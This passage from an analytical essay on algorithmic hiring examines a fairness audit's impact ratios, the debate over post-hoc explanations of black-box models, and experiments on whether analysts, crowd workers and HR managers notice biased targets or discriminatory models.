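| Census, women | 0.078 | 0.449 |
| Census, non-white people | 0.386 | 0.582 |
| Criminal justice, African-American defendants | 0.645 | 0.703 |

None of the ratios reached 0.8. Barach attributes this to education, weekly hours and other "merit" inputs, which the audit leaves unchanged and which are also correlated with sex and race. Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends on whether those inputs matter for the job. The audit cannot be used to determine this, because its measure of who deserves to pass is past income.

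Much of the improvement also came from men losing passes. The audit flagged 8.0% of the census decisions. Rejections that would have become passes made up 0.9% of all decisions, so the other 7.1% must have been passes that would have become rejections. Reversing them all would cut the overall pass rate from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Since women made up a third of the records, the ratios imply that the pass rate for women rose from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while the rate for men fell from about 18% to 8%. If the rate for men had stayed at 18%, the ratio would have been only about 0.2. One possible reason for the lost passes is that the audit treats people over 40 as disadvantaged and scores them as if they were younger. People over 40 tend to earn more, so this lowers their scores.

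Barach suggests using the audit to choose which cases a person should review, rather than to correct decisions automatically. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group membership. However, the audit defines a wrongful rejection using the same two scores, so an auditor who has them could list every such case directly.

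An earlier version of the audit ranked decisions by the share of the total feature attribution that came from protected traits. This ranking did worse than chance at finding the decisions those traits had changed, with an AUC of 0.27, because it ignored how close each applicant was to the cut-off. In the call centre, a career gap of +1.5 subtracts 0.6 from the score of every applicant who has one, but it changes the result only for those who would otherwise have passed.

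### Should anyone explain a model they cannot read?

Barach's audit also illustrates the main complaint about post-hoc explanations. One rejected applicant scored 28.1, and the copy with favoured traits scored 66.3. The audit itemises the difference using a simpler linear model fitted to the scores. This model attributes −9.8 points to sex, −7.2 to age and −4.5 to race. Together these account for 21.5 points, little more than half of the actual difference of 38.

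In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for these decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. Rudin reasons that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, so nobody would need the original, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

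*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends these methods but lists several later results that support their critics. Computing an explanation that is both readable and faithful is intractable for most models of any complexity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that popular attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Popoola and Sheppard add that a model can give two groups equal outcomes for different reasons, and that post-hoc methods cannot certify that its reasoning is fair. Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

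Oh replies that science has always used simplifications that are false in detail, and that an explanation can be valuable if its users know its limits and test what it suggests. In Oh's main example, researchers trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of pancreas tissue. The explanations highlighted fat cells near the clusters of cells that make insulin. The researchers then measured the distances between the fat cells and these clusters, and confirmed the association with diabetes in a separate statistical analysis that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index.

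This defence is persuasive for science, but its assumptions often fail in hiring. Oh assumes that the model approximates the real phenomenon well, which a poor target puts in doubt. Oh also sets aside proprietary systems, which include most vendors' hiring tools.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend post-hoc explanations on the basis of their practical results. They cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw heat maps as well as the AI's predictions. They also point out that people rely on human experts even though the reasons those experts give often don't match how they reached a judgement. They concede that explanations may fail to reveal spurious correlations.

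The radiology result does not carry over easily to hiring. Radiologists can judge whether the highlighted part of an X-ray contains a lesion, but a recruiter who sees −0.6 for a career gap cannot tell from the application whether the person would have done good work.

For a hiring model with a few inputs, Rudin's advice seems right. A readable model shows the exact penalty for a gap, and the firm can edit it, probably with little loss of accuracy. The advice is harder to follow when the inputs are the words of an interview. HireVue's model was also a weighted sum, but it had more than 16,000 inputs, and hundreds of them had no plain meaning. Lipton notes that a very large linear model can be less transparent than a small neural network.

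Neither side's preferred tool solves the problem of a poor target, because the dispute is mostly about whether an explanation matches the model. The call centre's three weights match its model perfectly but don't show that they were derived from the managers' marks. Hatherley and colleagues recommend adding "institutional explanations", which describe how and why the developers designed the system as they did. For a hiring system, these could include the target. An applicant who knows that the score predicts managers' marks can ask how the managers give them.

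## Experiments with people: who notices a wrong target

A clue in an explanation helps only if somebody recognises it. A firm's first chance to catch a poor target comes earlier, when an analyst chooses what to predict.

### Choosing a target with the accuracy on screen

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 students played a data scientist at a university during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one scenario, the university wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy. In the other, it wanted to find students whose academic performance was falling and offer them tutoring. For each problem, the participants had to choose a stand-in from a survey. All had taken a machine-learning course or tutorial, and 33 had applied machine learning to real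 problems.

Each scenario came with ten yes-or-no survey answers. For mental health, they ranged from frequent worry about mental health to frequent hand-washing and online grocery shopping. Participants could use one answer as the target or join two with "or", giving 55 candidates. The tool trained a model on any candidate they chose and showed its sensitivity, the share of people with a "yes" on the target whom the model correctly identified. The researchers had arranged the data so that the more relevant answers were harder to predict.

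Each participant used two of four versions of the tool. The plain version had no list of suggestions. The other three listed all 55 candidates, ranked by sensitivity, by relevance, or by both, with the candidates on the Pareto frontier first. The relevance score came from a language model that compared the wording of the target with the wording of the goal.

The table gives the differences between the final choices as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

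| Versions compared | Relevance by the software's score | Relevance by participants' judgements | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by both, against no list | +1.16 | +0.75 | −0.84 |
| Ranked by both, against ranked by sensitivity | +1.34 | +0.84 | −1.13 |
| Ranked by relevance, against ranked by sensitivity | +1.33 | +0.78 | −0.84 |

The first column makes the versions with a relevance score look better than they are, because the researchers graded users with the same score those users had seen. The second column is a fairer test. It uses participants' comparisons of pairs of targets, made before choosing, and its differences are over a third smaller. The 0.75 is just short of statistical significance.

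Participants with no list began with relevant candidates and drifted towards ones that were easier to predict. One person who had the list ranked by sensitivity noticed some higher figures, reconsidered and decided "there's a reason that this could be relevant". In every version, participants rated their final choices as moderately relevant on average and said they gave relevance and sensitivity similar weight, so those who had drifted apparently did not know it.

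Drifting is not always a mistake, since a perfectly relevant target is useless if nobody can predict it. Suppose the call centre's inputs are related to good work only through the target. Then

correlation of score with good work = (correlation of score with target) × (correlation of target with good work)

If the firm can predict managers' marks with a validity of 0.5, and the marks have a correlation of 0.3 with good work, the score's correlation with good work is 0.15. If it can predict how often callers' problems stay solved with a validity of 0.3, and that record has a correlation of 0.7 with good work, the score's correlation with good work is 0.21. Solved problems are the better target, but an analyst who sees only the validities will choose the marks. If the validity for solved problems were 0.2, the correlation would be 0.14, and the marks would be slightly better.

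Guo and colleagues did not tell participants how to weigh the two goals, so no choice was strictly wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the numbers on screen change which target people choose, but weaker evidence that the resulting models would be worse.

Showing a relevance score reduced the drift, and 18 of the 24 people who used the version ranked by both measures preferred it to the other version they tried. A score based on wording would probably help less in hiring, because "manager's rating of job performance" sounds almost identical to "job performance". The software would rate it as highly relevant no matter how unfairly the managers rated people.

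### Accurate details that hide the rule

Most people who work with a hiring model encounter it only after someone else has chosen the target. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested what readers notice at that stage. Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which most US lawyers must take. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

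The researchers recruited 83 crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. Each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each would pass. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the system. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this and charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. The extra details were accurate, but most of the charts covered things the model ignored. The profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide the rule.

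People with all the details agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with an average of 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed the model more often when it was wrong (89.3% compared with 75.3%). If the charts simply helped them to judge the candidates, that would not explain this second difference.

In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people wrote that they saw a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in each of the other two groups, and nobody in any group fully worked out the rule. The fairness ratings are less clear. On a seven-point scale, the group with the least information rated the model's racial fairness 3.9, and the other two rated it 4.8. Differences in ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics were not significant.

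The model was right 93.7% of the time, but passing everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. Among 20,000 candidates, the model makes about 220 more mistakes than that rule. The two differ only in how they treat Black men, so the Black men who passed the exam must have outnumbered those who failed by about 220. An employer can ask a vendor for the same comparison, which can reveal a useless model but not a poor target.

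The researchers designed this fault to be extreme and chose the details to distract from it. An ordinary dashboard may mislead people less, but its faults are also harder to notice than a rule that uses only race and gender.

### Naming the proxy

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do better when told about the fault. They asked 350 crowd workers to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with a model's prediction beside each application. The loans were real, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each. Among the applicants shown, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.67. The model used gender directly in one version of the study and university in the other, where some of the universities were women's colleges.

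Some participants also saw a bar chart of feature attributions. After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. In the university version, some participants also saw which universities were associated with women, while the rest got only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows the significant changes in how fair people thought the model was, on a five-point scale, and in the impact ratio of their own decisions. For the university version, "disclosure" covers both the failed test and the link between universities and gender.

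| What changed | Gender used: fairness rating | Gender used: impact ratio | University used: fairness rating | University used: impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | −0.89 | −0.13 | none | −0.10 |
| Disclosure, without explanations | none | none | −0.42 | none |
| Disclosure, with explanations | none | none | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| Both, compared with neither | −1.01 | none | −0.46 | none |

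Explanations helped people notice bias when the chart had a bar for gender, but not when it had one for university. In both versions, the explanations made people's decisions less equal, because participants predicted on-time repayment for fewer women. Some participants seem to have used the chart as a reason to agree with the model. When it showed a women's college counting against an applicant, one participant wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

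Disclosing the link raised the impact ratio by 0.16 among people who had explanations, but explanations had lowered the ratio in the first place. People given both explanations and disclosure had a ratio only 0.03 higher than people given neither, a difference that could easily be chance. Those given both recognised the bias but largely failed to correct it. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

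The study also cannot separate the effect of disclosure from that of practice, because every participant received at least one disclosure before the second set of applicants.

The call centre could similarly tell recruiters that the score predicts managers' marks and that managers favour people who stay late. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that recruiters might believe this and still not know which scores to adjust, or by how much. They would not have to work this out if the call centre corrected the marks or changed the target.

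### Whether people read explanations at all

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare styles of explanation, but found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. Their analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion and then chose again. The suggestion was right for 11 of the 15. Some participants saw no explanation, and the others saw the importance of each input as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

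In a later round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who received that explanation missed the instruction. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. The timings are better evidence. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and they took about half as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

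People who chose quickly were not necessarily being careless. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because easy cases need less thought.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. Texts persuaded people most, but with them, participants with no experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what the AI would have achieved alone.

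The link between agreement and attention matters for a model with label bias. A call-centre manager who admires people for staying late will usually agree with a model trained on that manager's own marks. If managers behave like these participants, they will spend the least time on the explanations that reflect their own prejudice.

### HR managers and staff

Professionals might do better than students and crowd workers. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested 410 human resources (HR) managers in Germany on a page recreated from a commercial ranking tool. On the original page, the top candidate had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and no reason was given for this.

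The managers judged five factual statements about the page, such as whether the person in second place had more suitable skills. They could answer yes, no or "you can't tell", so guessing would get about 1.7 right. They then did the same for a version of the page with one of three explanations: a list of important features, a counterfactual, or the model's general ranking criteria. The table shows the average number of correct answers without and then with an explanation, grouped by how the managers rated their own knowledge of AI. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

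| Explanation added | Low knowledge | Medium knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactual | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

On average, the managers rated the page as more trustworthy and useful with any of the three explanations, even though showing the ranking criteria made them worse at reading it. The one large gain is hard to interpret because that group started unusually low, so part of its improvement may be a return to normal. Everyone saw the plain page first and no group saw it twice, so tiredness could explain some of the falls.

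In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard of fairness measures for an invented job-matching system. They asked each person to choose an attribute, such as age, and name the group that the system treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, 14 answered incorrectly, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women".

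HR employees did not do significantly better than job seekers, though with 35 people in each group the study could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. People who spent longer on the task did better. Participants' scores on a test of how the measures worked made no significant difference to how well they did, probably because the dashboard displayed the worst-scoring groups and users could read off the answer. The measures are easy to confuse, and Verheyden and colleagues write at one point that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, although by their own definition it indicates fairness.

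Finding the worst-treated group is also easier than finding a poor target. The dashboard compared how often the system suggested vacancies to each group, but it had no record of how anyone performed at work.

### From online studies to hiring teams

None of these experiments asked hiring staff to find a wrong target in a hiring model. The closest is Guo and colleagues' study, but only 24 people used each version of the tool, so the measured difference of 1.16 is compatible with a true difference from about 0.5 to 1.8. Correll and colleagues' result of 12 out of 28 is similarly imprecise, since the true share could be from about 27% to 61%.

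The effect sizes are even less transferable because the data were invented. Guo and colleagues built a conflict between relevance and predictability into the data. If a firm's most relevant record is also its easiest to predict, an analyst who follows the accuracy figures will choose the right target. The direction of the effect seems more likely to carry over, because analysts in most firms can see accuracy on a screen but have to argue about which record is most relevant.

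Experienced staff know things that students and crowd workers do not. Someone who has run a call centre, for example, may see at once that short calls are a poor sign of good service. But experience can also create the prejudice, as it did for the managers who reward staying late. The two studies with HR participants give little reason to expect professionals to read a dashboard much better than anyone else.

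Recruiters at work also have choices that most participants in experiments lack. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes recruiters at Jobindex, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023 a recommender system has offered them a list of candidates first, and they decide job by job whether to consult it, often according to how difficult the job seems. Ignoring the list protects them from its faults but also makes those faults harder to study, because the jobs where they use it differ from those where they do not.

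Jobindex's recruiters also get feedback, unlike Spillner and colleagues' participants. The candidates they contact can respond positively or negatively to the job on offer, but these responses, like the replies on LinkedIn, show interest rather than suitability.
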